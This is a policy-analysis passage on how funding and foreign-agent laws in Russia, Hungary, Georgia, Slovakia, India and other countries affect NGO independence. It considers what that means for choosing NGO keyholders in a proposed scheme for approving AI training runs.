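Some NGOs refuse state money. Human Rights Watch accepts none, and Amnesty International accepts none for its research and campaigning. This protects them from pressure by governments, but not by private donors. In 2020 Human Rights Watch said it had returned $470,000 to a Saudi businessman who had donated it on condition that it not support work on gay and transgender rights in the Middle East and North Africa. Human Rights Watch called its decision to accept the gift deeply regrettable.

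Relief organisations can seldom refuse government money, because few private donors can pay for food and shelter on the same scale. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze US foreign aid, and in March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that it had cancelled 83% of the US Agency for International Development's programmes. The Norwegian Refugee Council had to suspend US-funded relief work in nearly 20 countries. Many grantees had to stop work when they lost the money, so they were dependent by the definition used here, even though they had done nothing wrong.

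The cuts are weaker evidence that the money had controlled what grantees said. The government cancelled thousands of programmes, many of them run by organisations that had never criticised it, so avoiding criticism did not protect a grant. But a funder that can withdraw money this quickly is a danger for a keyholder even if it has never done so as a punishment, because an NGO that has watched others close may be careful about criticising the next government without being told to.

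In March 2025, the National Endowment for Democracy, which Naím had defended as independent of the US government despite being funded by it, sued that government for withholding money Congress had approved. So a grantee can oppose its main funder when the law entitles it to the money, although the endowment risked little by suing because its money was already being withheld. A government has less leverage over an NGO whose grant is fixed by law for several years than over one whose grant an official renews each year, and whoever assigns keyholder seats could treat the two differently.

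Government money is more worrying when the government that pays also holds a key. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. That money would hardly matter in a scheme with no British or European seat, but if Britain and the European Union each held a key, METR would be judging workloads alongside two of its funders. Likewise, a grant from a small state that owns no chips and has no seat is much less worrying than one of equal size from the United States.

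### Does funding change what people say?

Beyond individual cases, the largest body of evidence on funders' influence comes from medicine, where many researchers have compared studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled such comparisons from 75 papers. Drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

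This is a correlation, because nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Manufacturers may pay for trials of products they already expect to work, or choose a comparison that makes their own drug look good. In the second case, funding affects the result through the choice of question, and nobody has to falsify an answer.

The closest evidence for NGOs is *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), in which Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched grants from American companies' foundations with public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. Officials reading them may have thought they were hearing from two independent parties.

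The timing makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of funded and unfunded groups, because a non-profit's long-standing opinions can't explain a change that follows a grant. It doesn't settle the cause, because a company may give to a non-profit that was about to speak up anyway, or the money may pay for a comment that the non-profit had always wanted to write. The effect is much the same for the official who counts the comments, and would be for a keyholder scheme that counts signatures. A gatekeeper could compare an applicant's public positions in the year before and the year after each of its largest grants. A sudden change would justify further questions, but an NGO whose funder had chosen it for its views would show no change.

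## How did Russia's foreign-agent law come to exclude critics who take no foreign money?

A gatekeeper could look an applicant up on a government's list instead of investigating the applicant's funders itself. A foreign-agent law labels or restricts organisations or people said to receive foreign money or act under foreign influence, and Russia's Justice Ministry publishes a register of those it has labelled. The total had reached 1,227 by July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Paper on the Human Rights Situation in the Russian Federation*. The original 2012 law covered only NGOs that received foreign money. Parliament dropped the foreign-money requirement in 2022, and only 4% of the people and organisations the ministry added in 2025 had received any.

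### Foreign money and "political activity"

The 2012 law applied to Russian NGOs that received money or property from abroad and engaged in political activity. These NGOs had to apply to join the register or face a fine. In June 2014 parliament gave the ministry the power to add NGOs without their consent.

Both conditions were loose from the start. The law set no minimum sum, and Russia's Constitutional Court confirmed in 2014 that the amount made no difference. Money could also count as foreign after passing through another Russian organisation. The European Court of Human Rights collected examples in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), a case brought by 73 Russian NGOs and some of their directors. In one, an NGO overpaid an Oslo hotel for conference rooms, and officials treated the refund as foreign funding. In another, the election monitor Golos turned down prize money from Norway,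 but a Russian court held that Golos had received the money because refusing it showed "the authority of an owner". That ruling was reversed only after an extraordinary review.

Officials could treat almost anything as political activity. The law exempted health care, charity and the protection of plants and animals, among other fields, but officials still counted cleaning river banks and handing out condoms and syringes as political. A 2016 amendment explicitly added publishing views on government decisions and running opinion polls to the definition. The environmental group Baikal Wave lost its exemption because it had commented on official decisions about the environment, which environmental groups can hardly avoid doing.

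Parliament then extended the law to foreign media in 2017, to individuals who worked with those media or shared their material in 2019, and to anyone engaged in political activity with foreign money in 2020. Even a tiny sum could be enough for a listing. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), which joined 107 applications from NGOs, media organisations and individuals, the European Court describes how the authorities listed and then closed the League of Voters Foundation, another election monitor, over a donation of less than €3. The foundation could not check whether the donor was foreign. The ministry also listed Artem Vazhenkov, a fellow election monitor, because he had cashed in his airline miles with someone who was not Russian.

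### A second list for foreign organisations

In 2015 Russia added a law on "undesirable" organisations, which lets the Prosecutor General's office ban a foreign NGO that it considers a threat to the constitutional order, defence or national security. A banned organisation can't keep an office, run projects or publish in Russia. According to *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*, from the EU asylum agency (EUAA), people in Russia who take part in a banned organisation's activities face a fine the first time and up to four years in prison for a repeat offence. Organisers can face six years. Sharing a link to the organisation's website can count as taking part.

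Russia had banned 367 organisations by July 2026, a third of them in the previous 12 months. They include Amnesty International, Stanford University and Human Rights Watch, which is therefore not a disinterested source on the bans. Since August 2024 Russia has also been able to ban organisations that foreign state bodies founded or take part in. That could include an international body that governments set up to run a keyholder scheme.

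### Influence without money

The law of July 2022 replaced all earlier foreign-agent rules. It defines a foreign agent as any person or organisation that has received foreign support "and/or is under foreign influence in other forms" and that engages in certain activities, such as politics or publishing information for the general public. Influence can include "coercion, persuasion and other methods". A foreign source can be a foreigner, a Russian who receives money from one, or any person "under the influence" of either.

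Read literally, this definition has no limit. If a German report on pollution changes a Russian campaigner's mind, she is under foreign influence. If she then persuades a colleague, he is too, even though nobody has paid anyone.

On 4 December 2026 the ministry used this freedom to list three people and Bok o Bok ("Side by Side"), a project it accused of promoting LGBT relationships. It said that all four had spread false information about government policy and shared material from other foreign agents, and that the three people had opposed the war in Ukraine. It did not mention money in any of the four entries, or in its July 2026 entry for the politician Boris Nadezhdin, whom it listed for similar reasons and for calling on people to join unauthorised rallies. Because the ministry treats sharing a foreign agent's material as a ground for listing, each new listing makes it easier to justify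 others.

Oleg Sviridenko, Russia's deputy justice minister, told a parliamentary commission that only 4% of foreign agents would qualify if foreign funding were still the only test. Meduza's *Russia’s Justice Ministry says 96% of new ‘foreign agents’ receive no foreign funding*, citing the newspaper Kommersant, quotes him as adding that "money isn’t even needed anymore". He was explaining why the law had to change, since under the old test his staff would have been searching for money that did not exist.

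In 2025 the ministry listed 178 people and 37 organisations, and 4% of those 215 is about nine. Treating every listing as proof of foreign funding would therefore be wrong in about 206 cases, or 96%. The ministry may have missed some payments, but it had no reason to understate them. The error rate would be lower for names added before 2022, when the ministry still had to find some foreign money, even if only €3. Even when an organisation did receive foreign money, that would not show that it depended on the funder.

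The Russian rights group OVD-Info, in its *Rule 9.2 submission on the implementation of individual and general measures* (2026), counted 173 people and organisations that the ministry listed in 2025 for speaking out against the war, 80% of that year's listings. For a keyholder scheme, such a listing is therefore better evidence of public opposition to the Russian government than of foreign control. It doesn't prove independence, because a critic of Russia may depend on another government, and the ministry could list an organisation it secretly ran to make it look like a critic.

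In a 2023 survey by a Russian polling organisation, which the applicants in *Kobaliya* submitted, 61% of respondents defined foreign agents as traitors who spread lies for money from unfriendly states. A panel member who didn't know about the 2022 change might not think of foreign agents as traitors, but might still wrongly assume that they all take foreign money.

### What happens to a listed organisation

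A listed organisation must send the ministry regular reports on its activities and finances, and it must put a notice of its status on everything it publishes, including social media posts. Other people who mention it in the media or online must add the notice too, and courts have fined some who did not.

The restrictions on a foreign agent have grown almost every year. It can't organise public events, support election campaigns, receive state money, join official advisory boards or sell advertising. Since 2025 it has been barred from educational work for any age group; the earlier ban covered only children and state schools. Its income from rent, dividends, interest and royalties goes into a special bank account that it can't use until it leaves the register.

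Two of the bans are directly relevant to a seat over AI compute. Foreign agents may not operate critical information infrastructure. If Russia put the equipment for signing workloads in that category, a listed NGO would break the law by using its key. Foreign agents also may not nominate members of the public monitoring boards that inspect prisons. When parliament introduced this rule in 2018, the boards were the only civil-society bodies with access to prisons and the authority to raise human rights problems there. Russia therefore already uses the register to decide who can fill seats for independent monitors.

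Foreign agents who break the rules are also now more likely to be prosecuted. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin signed a law that lets the authorities bring criminal charges after one administrative violation instead of two within a year. Lawmakers said that many foreign agents were ignoring the rules, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute ‘Foreign Agents’*. The maximum sentence is two years for most violations. OVD-Info counted 25 criminal sentences in 2025, up from one in 2024, and 1,058 administrative cases, up from 750. It had counted another 1,002 administrative cases in 2026 when it reported at the end of March.

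The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved further changes on 9 June 2026. *Amendments to Russia’s Foreign Agents Legislation*, by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), sets out the main ones:

- Banks must give the authorities details of a foreign agent's accounts, deposits and transactions within three working days of a request. This was to start 180 days after the law's publication, so not before December 2026.
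- Foreign agents lose the protection of a general law that limits how officials impose and enforce requirements, which makes inspections easier.
- An organisation that asks to leave the register and fails must usually wait a year before it can ask again.

The bank rule is the only one of these that could help uncover foreign control, since it would show who pays whom. But it applies only after the ministry has put someone on the register, so the ministry can list them before looking for evidence.

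### The government's case and the court's answer

The Russian government told the European Court that "agent" is an ordinary legal word for someone who acts for another, with no suggestion of spying. It argued that the public had a right to know which groups were using foreign money to influence policy, that national security required this, and that listed NGOs remained free to speak. It also presented the law as normal international practice, comparing it with the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. Foreign money that reached an NGO through a domestic intermediary posed a real difficulty, and the government said it could hardly police such payments if it had to prove that each recipient knew where the money came from.

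In *Ecodefence* the court agreed that transparency about NGO funding can be a legitimate aim, and that foreign involvement in elections or political movements may justify stricter rules. But it found the law's key terms, "political activity" and "foreign funding", so broad that an NGO could not predict when they would apply.

The court also objected that the law treated any foreign money as proof of foreign control. An NGO could not rebut this by showing that it chose its own programmes and priorities, because the law made such evidence irrelevant. None of the applicants had acted on a foreigner's orders, and nobody had claimed that they had. In *Kobaliya*, the court rejected the comparison with the US act because that act requires evidence that the agent works under a foreign principal's direction or control.

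The register also gave the public little new information. Since 2006, every Russian NGO had been required to publish an annual report on its activities and funding, with a separate section for foreign sources. The 2012 law made foreign agents report up to four times as often and pay for an audit, but it did not require any new kinds of information. The government never explained what was wrong with the old system.

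By *Kobaliya*, the court thought the law had become worse, and wrote that it "bears the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime". The court heard only part of Russia's side, because the government had stopped responding to new cases after March 2022 and never defended the 2022 law there. But Sviridenko's later remarks support the court's conclusion, because he said openly that the ministry no longer needs to find any money.

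Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. As of March 2026 it had not paid the compensation the court ordered in *Ecodefence* or repealed the law, according to OVD-Info.

### What happened to Memorial

International Memorial documented political repression in the Soviet Union, and its sister organisation, the Memorial Human Rights Centre, worked on present-day abuses. Russia put both on its foreign-agent register while the law still required foreign money. Courts then fined International Memorial a total of 4.5 million roubles in 20 cases for publishing without the foreign-agent label, and fined the centre 1.6 million roubles in eight. The unlabelled material included a database of victims of Soviet repression and a board game about Soviet history.

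In December 2021 two Russian courts ordered both Memorial organisations to close for "gross and repetitive" violations. The European Court found that the main grounds were web pages left unlabelled before the rules formally required labels there, and one unstamped book at a book fair. It had asked Russia to wait until it ruled on the case, but in April 2022 the authorities struck International Memorial off the register of legal entities. They also seized its Moscow office. Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize later that year.

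Members of the movement carried on, and the authorities continued to target them. In 2025 the ministry listed Memorial's project supporting political prisoners, along with several people from its new human rights centre. A Moscow court fined the centre's executive director, Anastasia Garina, 30,000 roubles (€326) for acting as a foreign agent without being on the register. In February 2026 Russia declared two Memorial associations "undesirable", although both are registered abroad and do no work in Russia.

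Two months later the Supreme Court banned what it called the "International Public Movement Memorial" as extremist. It refused to let lawyers for some Memorial organisations take part in the case. Anyone who now works for a Memorial organisation in Russia risks a long prison sentence. The authorities also treated OVD-Info as a branch of Memorial, and it had to stop giving legal help. OVD-Info therefore has a stake in how outsiders see these laws, but much of its account of Memorial concerns public court rulings and official listings.

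### Why good standing at home is a dangerous requirement

A keyholder scheme might well require every NGO to be in good legal standing in its home country, which would easily screen out fraudsters and shell organisations. ECOSOC does something milder when it asks a national NGO's home government for its views. But Russia's Justice Ministry would decide whether Russian applicants met the good-standing requirement. It can list an NGO as a foreign agent by its own order, and the NGO can only challenge the decision afterwards, as several members of Memorial did without success.

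Narrowing the eligibility rule would not solve the problem. If the scheme ignored the foreign-agent label and rejected only NGOs that had broken the law, a fine for one post published without the label could disqualify an NGO. If it required only a valid registration, a court could disqualify an NGO by dissolving it, as happened to Memorial. If it accepted good standing in whichever country an organisation is registered in, Russian groups that have moved abroad would qualify, but those still in Russia would depend on the ministry tolerating them.

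The requirement would do the most damage if the scheme reserved a seat for a Russian NGO. Suppose ten apply, of which eight are independent and two are GONGOs. If the ministry lists the eight as foreign agents, the gatekeeper has to give the seat to a GONGO. Under a 7-of-9 rule, that one captured seat can supply the seventh approval a run needs.

Russia could use the same requirement to remove a sitting keyholder if it applied throughout the term. If an NGO refused a workload in March, Russia could label it a foreign agent by April, and it would lose its seat. Its replacement, having seen this, might be more willing to sign.

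Dropping the requirement would end Russia's formal veto, but Russia could still declare the whole scheme "undesirable", which would put any keyholder inside the country at risk of prison. Exiles are safer, but Human Rights Watch reports that under a law of August 2026, those convicted of breaking the foreign-agent rules can have their Russian bank accounts frozen and lose consular services such as passport renewal. A gatekeeper would therefore still need to ask, as EITI does of its NGO members, whether fear of reprisals affects what candidates say. A candidate with a second nationality and no property or close relatives in Russia would probably be the freest to vote.

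The gatekeeper could still read the ministry's reasons for a listing. If those reasons named a foreign funder or described instructions from abroad, the gatekeeper could ask the applicant about the allegation and check its accounts. The entries of 4 December 2026 do neither, so the gatekeeper would have nothing to check.

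## How did Hungary's NGO laws work, and how were they undone?

Unlike Russia, which left the European Convention on Human Rights and kept its foreign-agent law, Hungary belongs to the European Union, whose Court of Justice can fine member states that ignore its rulings. Even so, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, which governed for 16 years, made foreign-funded NGOs carry a public label. The requirement lasted four years and ended after a court ruling. Fidesz later set up an office that accused government critics of serving foreign interests. The office closed only after Fidesz lost the 2026 election.

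### The 2017 label

The June 2017 law applied to associations and foundations that received at least 7.2 million forints (roughly €20,000) a year from abroad. They had to register with a court as an "organization receiving foreign funding", report their foreign money every year and put the label on their websites and publications, according to *What Is The Problem With The Hungarian Law On Foreign Funded NGOs?* (2024) by the Hungarian rights group TASZ. The government also published a list of these organizations online. NGOs had to report the name, city and country of any foreign donor who gave 500,000 forints (about €1,400) or more, according to a summary on publicgoods.eu.

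The threshold made the law more predictable than Russia's, which had none. But a fixed sum is a poor measure of dependence on foreign money. A charity with a budget of €10 million would have had to register over a foreign grant of €20,000, or 0.2% of its income, while an NGO funded entirely by Hungarian government grants would have carried no label. Magyar Hírlap's *NGO Transparency Law Passed* (2017) reported that EU money did not count if it reached the NGO through Hungarian state bodies. The law therefore favoured foreign money that Hungarian officials distributed.

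The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, reviewed the law. It accepted that a state may want transparent NGO funding to prevent undue foreign political influence, money laundering and terrorist financing. The commission praised parliament for removing a clause that would have automatically dissolved NGOs for breaking the rules. However, the Council of Europe's *Hungarian law on foreign-funded NGOs* (2017) reports that the final text only partly met the commission's main recommendations. Hungarian politicians were attacking foreign-funded NGOs at the time, and the commission warned that in this climate the label could stigmatise them and discourage their legitimate work (quoted in The Orange Files' *The NGO Law*).

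### Why the EU's court struck it down

The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected quickly. The law took effect on 27 June 2017, and the Commission sent its first formal letter on 14 July and sued Hungary on 7 December, according to the environmental law charity ClientEarth. The Court of Justice ruled two and a half years later.

On 18 June 2020 the Court held that Hungary had broken EU law by making these NGOs register, declare their foreign support and publish it (*The restrictions imposed by Hungary on the financing of civil organisations*, 2020). The duties restricted the free movement of capital because they discriminated against money from abroad and could deter foreign donors. They also breached the rights to private life, data protection and freedom of association. ClientEarth's summary adds that the duties could create a "generalized climate of mistrust" towards the NGOs.

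The Court accepted that making NGO funding more transparent can be a legitimate aim, since some NGOs have considerable influence on public life. Hungary lost because it treated all foreign support above the threshold as suspect without showing that the support posed a real threat. The European Court of Human Rights later raised a similar objection to Russia's law.

Parliament repealed the law on 18 May 2021, 11 months after the judgment, and replaced it with another. From 1 July 2021 the public register no longer mentioned foreign support, according to the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Law on the Transparency of Organisations*.

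### An office that could accuse but not fine

In December 2023 parliament passed a law on "the protection of national sovereignty", which created the Sovereignty Protection Office. The office began work on 1 February 2024. Its task was to identify people and organisations that acted in the interest of foreign states or other foreign actors, particularly with foreign support, and might influence voters or democratic processes.

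The office could not fine or close an NGO, but it could demand any information, including personal data, pass it to other authorities and publish its conclusions. Liboreiro reports in *Brussels takes Hungary to court over its controversial 'national sovereignty' law* that the secret services had to help the office and that it could see classified documents. The law gave the people the office accused no way to contest its findings.

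The office was formally independent, but its president, Tamás Lánczi, had been editor of the magazine *Figyelő* in 2018 when it printed a list of activists and intellectuals it called agents of the financier George Soros. According to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office*, the office investigated the parties of the opposition coalition, the anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary and the investigative news outlet Átlátszó. Its 2025 budget was 6.2 billion forints (about €17 million), and that year it signed a communications contract worth 1.2 billion forints.

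An accusation from a state office can do harm even without a fine. Donors may not want to be named in the next report, and sources may stop calling a journalist whose records the state can demand. The accused organisation has to spend time answering the charge. The office could also pass its findings to other authorities, so a report might not end the matter. Some people will keep quiet to avoid coming to the office's attention at all.

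Átlátszó fought back by suing the office for damage to its reputation, and the Budapest Metropolitan Court found in its favour at first instance. The office argued in its defence that its "reports" were opinions rather than facts, so no court could examine whether they were true. Anyone vetting NGOs should therefore not treat these reports as evidence of foreign control, since the office itself says they can't be checked.

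Public attacks can also bring an NGO support. When the Court struck down the 2017 law, the Civilization coalition of Hungarian NGOs (2020) issued a press release titled "All this law did was bring us closer together". But these organisations had survived and were celebrating a victory, and people who had stopped speaking or donating wouldn't have signed it.

### The blacklist that parliament never passed

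In 2025 Fidesz members of parliament proposed a bill that would have gone much further. It would have let the government blacklist organisations at the office's suggestion. Blacklisted organisations would have needed official permission to take foreign money, and would have become ineligible for the 1% of income tax that Hungarians can assign to a non-profit.

The bill was still on hold in February 2026, according to Telex's *Law establishing Sovereignty Protection Office violates EU law* (2026). Telex adds that the bill had prompted more people than ever to assign 1% of their income tax to independent media. Telex asks its own readers for this money, so it benefited from the reaction it describes. Fidesz lost its majority in April 2026, and the office that would have suggested names for the blacklist no longer exists.

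An NGO would have had reason to worry about the bill even while parliament took no action on it. An NGO that depended on foreign grants could not know whether it could accept next year's money, and the safest response was to avoid attracting the office's attention.

### Fidesz's case

Fidesz presented the 2017 law as a transparency measure. Gergely Gulyás, then deputy leader of its parliamentary group, pointed out that the Venice Commission had itself called access to information on foreign funding a legitimate objective, according to Daily News Hungary's *Fidesz accepts Venice Commission recommendations concerning civil organisations law*. After the 2020 judgment, the justice minister, Judit Varga, said that society could legitimately expect NGOs to be open about their money. She also noted that the EU keeps a register of organisations that try to influence its decisions, and that the Commission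 had proposed in 2016 to make registration mandatory, according to the Hungarian Government's *We are committed to transparency of non-governmental organisations* (2020). The comparison is partly fair, but the EU's register covers lobbyists wherever their money comes from.

Orbán justified the 2023 law by saying that Hungary needed protection from undue political interference. Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally, KDNP, still held this view in June 2026, when the new parliament debated closing the office. Hajnalka Juhász of KDNP wanted to reform or even strengthen the office, according to Telex's *This office was the embodiment of corruption* (2026). Lánczi said that closing it damaged Hungary's ability to govern itself and its "democratic self-defence", and had earlier claimed that Brussels ordered the closure. Fidesz argued that the country was losing one of its most important defences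 just as it faced grave threats from east and west, as Székely reported in *Lánczi Tamás szerint „a magyar szuverenitás intézményes védelmét gyengítették” azok, akik megszavazták* (2026).

Governments interfere in each other's elections, and the European Commission never disputed that Hungary could ban foreign financing of its parties and candidates. The Sovereignty Protection Office is harder to defend, because it could investigate almost anyone without a judge's approval and targeted the governing party's opponents.

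### What the Advocate General found

The Commission took the 2023 law to the Court of Justice in October 2024, but did not ask the judges to suspend it in the meantime. On 12 February 2026 Juliane Kokott, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, recommended that it rule against Hungary. Such opinions don't bind the judges, though they usually indicate the outcome. The Court's press release, *Advocate General Kokott* (2026), gives these grounds:

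- Competence: Hungary claimed that its sovereignty, national identity and national security gave it the exclusive right to make such a law. Kokott disagreed, because the office's investigative powers were legally binding and could affect business across borders.
- Services: the powers to investigate and publish, and the duty to cooperate, indirectly discriminated against foreign service providers. They also went partly beyond what Hungary needed to protect its democratic debate.
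- Online services: Hungary set stricter rules for providers based in other EU countries than those countries did, without telling them first.
- Capital: the restrictions on activities with foreign support limited the free movement of capital.
- Expression: the threat of an investigation, a stigmatising report or criminal proceedings could lead journalists and publishers to censor themselves. So could the duty to help identify anonymous sources.
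- Association: the law made it harder for organisations to work, raise money and achieve their aims.
- Legal privilege: it was not clear that the office had to respect confidentiality between lawyers and their clients.
- Personal data: the law let the office process personal data without clear, precise and proportionate limits.

Like the Court in 2020, Kokott accepted much of the law's purpose. She thought a state could legitimately act against foreign disinformation and against efforts to sway its politics for a foreign power. Her finding on self-censorship matters most for choosing keyholders, because it means an office with no power to punish can still change what an NGO is willing to say, and perhaps how it would vote.

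### The election and the end of the office

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to Wahl's chronology *Hungary* (2026). The party had promised to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, and its majority was large enough to do so. Fidesz had written the office into the constitution, which only a two-thirds majority can change, and the law abolishing it also needed two thirds, as Német noted in *Az Országgyűlés megszavazta a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal megszüntetését* (2026). With only 120 seats, Tisza could have governed but would have needed opposition votes to close the office.

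Parliament removed the Sovereignty Protection Office from the constitution on 15 June and voted to abolish it on 30 June, by 135 votes to 44 with six abstentions. The law states that the office performed no real public function and served only political interests. President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz appointee whom Magyar had urged to resign, signed the law at once. *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették* (Windisch, 2026) reports that the official gazette published it the same night, so it took effect in mid-July. All the office's open proceedings ended. The justice ministry took over its assets but not its work, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026).

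It is less clear how much of the rest of the 2023 law, which also dealt with foreign money in election campaigns, remains in force. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) describes the vote as repealing the law, while Telex and Xinhua mention only the end of the office.

The Court of Justice had not ruled on the 2023 law by early July. Wahl lists no judgment up to mid-August, and there seems to have been none since. The Court can still rule unless the Commission drops the case, because the Court judges a country's law as it stood when the Commission's deadline for changing it expired.

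| | 2017 label | Sovereignty Protection Office |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 June 2017 | 1 February 2024 |
| Commission sued | December 2017 | October 2024 |
| Court of Justice | Ruled against Hungary in June 2020 | Adverse opinion in February 2026, no known ruling |
| End | 1 July 2021 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Duration | Four years | Almost two and a half years |

### Why a keyholder scheme can't wait for the courts

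An NGO that lost its chance of a keyholder seat because of the 2017 label would have missed every vote for four years, until the label disappeared. A court order to take the NGO off the list wouldn't undo any training run the other keyholders had approved in the meantime.

A gatekeeper that follows national law until a court says otherwise gives the government the benefit of the doubt for as long as the case lasts, though it might think it is being neutral. In early 2020 the label was valid Hungarian law and the government was defending it in court, so a cautious gatekeeper would have applied it. By then the Venice Commission had been warning for almost three years that the label could stigmatise NGOs.

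A gatekeeper also cannot count on elections to remove a body like the Sovereignty Protection Office. Orbán's opponents needed a landslide to do it, and a narrower win would have left the office's head, Tamás Lánczi, in place with the power to investigate NGOs applying for a keyholder seat.

The change of government doesn't settle which Hungarian NGOs are independent, either. An NGO may still depend on a single donor even though the office attacked it, or may now have friends among Magyar's ministers after years of opposing Orbán. The gatekeeper would have to check for both problems, using each NGO's current accounts and the names of the people who run it.

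## How far have such laws spread, and what do they do to NGOs?

Restrictions on foreign-funded NGOs are older than Russia's register and have spread well beyond its neighbours. In 2004 Zimbabwe's ruling party passed a bill that would have banned foreign NGOs, but President Robert Mugabe did not sign it, according to CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society's lifeline*. *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), by Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had restricted foreign money for NGOs over the previous two decades. Many more have acted since, not all of them by labelling NGOs. Some governments require permission for each grant, tax the money, close organisations in bulk or put foreign NGOs under police supervision.

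### Labels and registers

Georgia has two labelling laws. The first, from 2024, requires NGOs and media outlets that get more than 20% of their funding from abroad to register as "serving the interests of a foreign power". Parliament adopted the second, a Foreign Agents Registration Act, on 1 April 2025. It covers organisations and individuals that take foreign money and carry out "political activities" for a foreign principal, and violations carry up to five years in prison. The 20% threshold comes closer to measuring dependence than the fixed sum Hungary used, but neither Georgian law makes registration depend on whether a donor actually gives instructions.

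A group of NGOs and media organisations challenged Georgia's foreign agents act at the European Court of Human Rights in September 2025, and the court has begun examining the case, according to The Messenger's *Council of Europe Rights Commissioner Challenges Georgia's Foreign Agents Law* (2026). In October 2025 the Venice Commission asked Georgia to repeal or revise the act and its other new funding laws, according to Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia's Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision*. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, told the court in September 2026 that the act's controls were as intrusive as those in Russia. There is no known ruling yet.

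Slovakia's courts acted faster, and its disclosure rules were in force for about eight months, compared with four years for Hungary's label. In April 2025 parliament required NGOs to file a public statement naming donors and the amounts they gave. An earlier proposal to label NGOs that received more than €5,000 as "organisations with foreign support" did not go ahead, according to Philea's *Controversial Slovakian NGO Bill Declared Unconstitutional* (2026). A group of opposition members of parliament and the public ombudsman challenged the disclosure law, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in December 2025. The contested rules stopped applying in February 2026, when the ruling was officially published, and the law formally expired in August because parliament had not corrected it, as Ščepánová reports in *NGO Law Ruled Unconstitutional Expires*.

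Pressure on NGOs continued after the ruling was published. Two weeks later, the government announced a large audit of NGOs under powers it already had, covering public funding, procurement, labour law and data protection (Kalin, 2026, *When civil society repression looks like ordinary administration*). Prime Minister Robert Fico justified the audit by saying that some NGOs act like political parties but have no public oversight or political responsibility, and that the court was shielding them from scrutiny (TASR, 2026, *PM Fico*). Part of this is fair, since an NGO that spends public money should expect an audit. But if a keyholder scheme turned away every applicant under investigation, a government could block any NGO by auditing the whole sector.

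Kyrgyzstan adopted a law on "foreign representatives" in 2024, modelled on Russia's. StanRadar, a Central Asian news site hostile to foreign-funded NGOs, reported that September that the country officially had about 25,000 NGOs, some 2,000 of them living on foreign grants. It described many as paralysed, with no idea what to do next. In April 2026 the same site ran a commentary on why the law wasn't working. A gatekeeper can learn very little from a register that few of the intended organisations have joined, because an NGO missing from it may have no foreign money or may be ignoring the law.

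### Permission for foreign money

In India an NGO needs a registration from the Home Ministry, or the ministry's prior permission, before it can accept foreign money. Registration lasts five years, and the ministry decides whether to renew it. Amendments in 2020 stopped NGOs from passing foreign money on to other NGOs, limited administrative costs to 20% of it and made all recipients open an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. The ban on passing money on does most harm to small local groups that no foreign donor knows. The government said it wanted to prevent misuse of the money. India's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in April 2022, holding that nobody has an absolute right to receive foreign contributions.

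Georgia has gone further than India by making unapproved grants a crime. Under amendments of 4 March 2026, a person who receives or uses a foreign grant without the government's consent can go to prison for up to six years, and a court can liquidate an organisation that does so. ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia’s Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026) explains that the donor normally applies for consent with a draft of the grant agreement, and the government alone decides. NGOs with unspent money from older grants had a month to request permission to use it.

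Georgia's definition of a grant can include technical assistance, such as expertise or technology transfer, even if the NGO pays for it. A Georgian NGO might therefore need the government's consent before a keyholder scheme could give it a signing device and teach its staff to assess training runs. In April, parliament exempted some funds used by diplomatic missions and international organisations, according to ICNL's *Update on Amendments to Georgia’s Law on Grants* (2026). The exemption might cover an international body's own spending on a keyholder scheme, but it is less clear that the NGO could accept the body's help.

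The government has used these powers selectively. The Messenger's *Human Rights Watch* (2026) summarises a July study based on interviews with 15 activists, lawyers and NGO leaders and on partial replies from officials. The rejected grants included British money for election monitoring and support for an LGBT organisation's health services. A decree requires grants to match official priorities, so an NGO can receive a grant to check the government only if the government accepts that work as a priority.

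Georgia also froze the accounts of 12 independent groups in 2025, during a criminal investigation into alleged sabotage at the 2024 protests. One group had secured enough funding to last until the end of 2026 but couldn't access it. A reserve protects an NGO if it loses a donor, but not if the government freezes its account. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) announced in December 2026 that the organisation had intervened at the European Court over the misuse of such financial measures.

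Georgia's prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, has defended this approach by saying that outsiders invented NGOs and used them as the main instrument of foreign interference. The Georgian service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, carried the remark in September. Foreign governments do fund NGOs partly to gain influence. But his claim covers the whole sector, so a gatekeeper can't use it to tell an NGO that takes orders from one that chooses its own work.

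### Taxes, closures and supervision

El Salvador's Foreign Agents Law, passed in May 2025, imposes a 30% tax on foreign payments to the people and groups it covers. A donor who wants an NGO to have $100,000 after tax must send about $143,000. The government can grant exemptions, which may matter more than the rate, because an NGO that receives one has a reason to keep officials happy. President Nayib Bukele's government presented the law as a way to ensure transparency and prevent foreign interference. Two months after the law passed, the human rights group Cristosal suspended its work in the country and moved its staff abroad.

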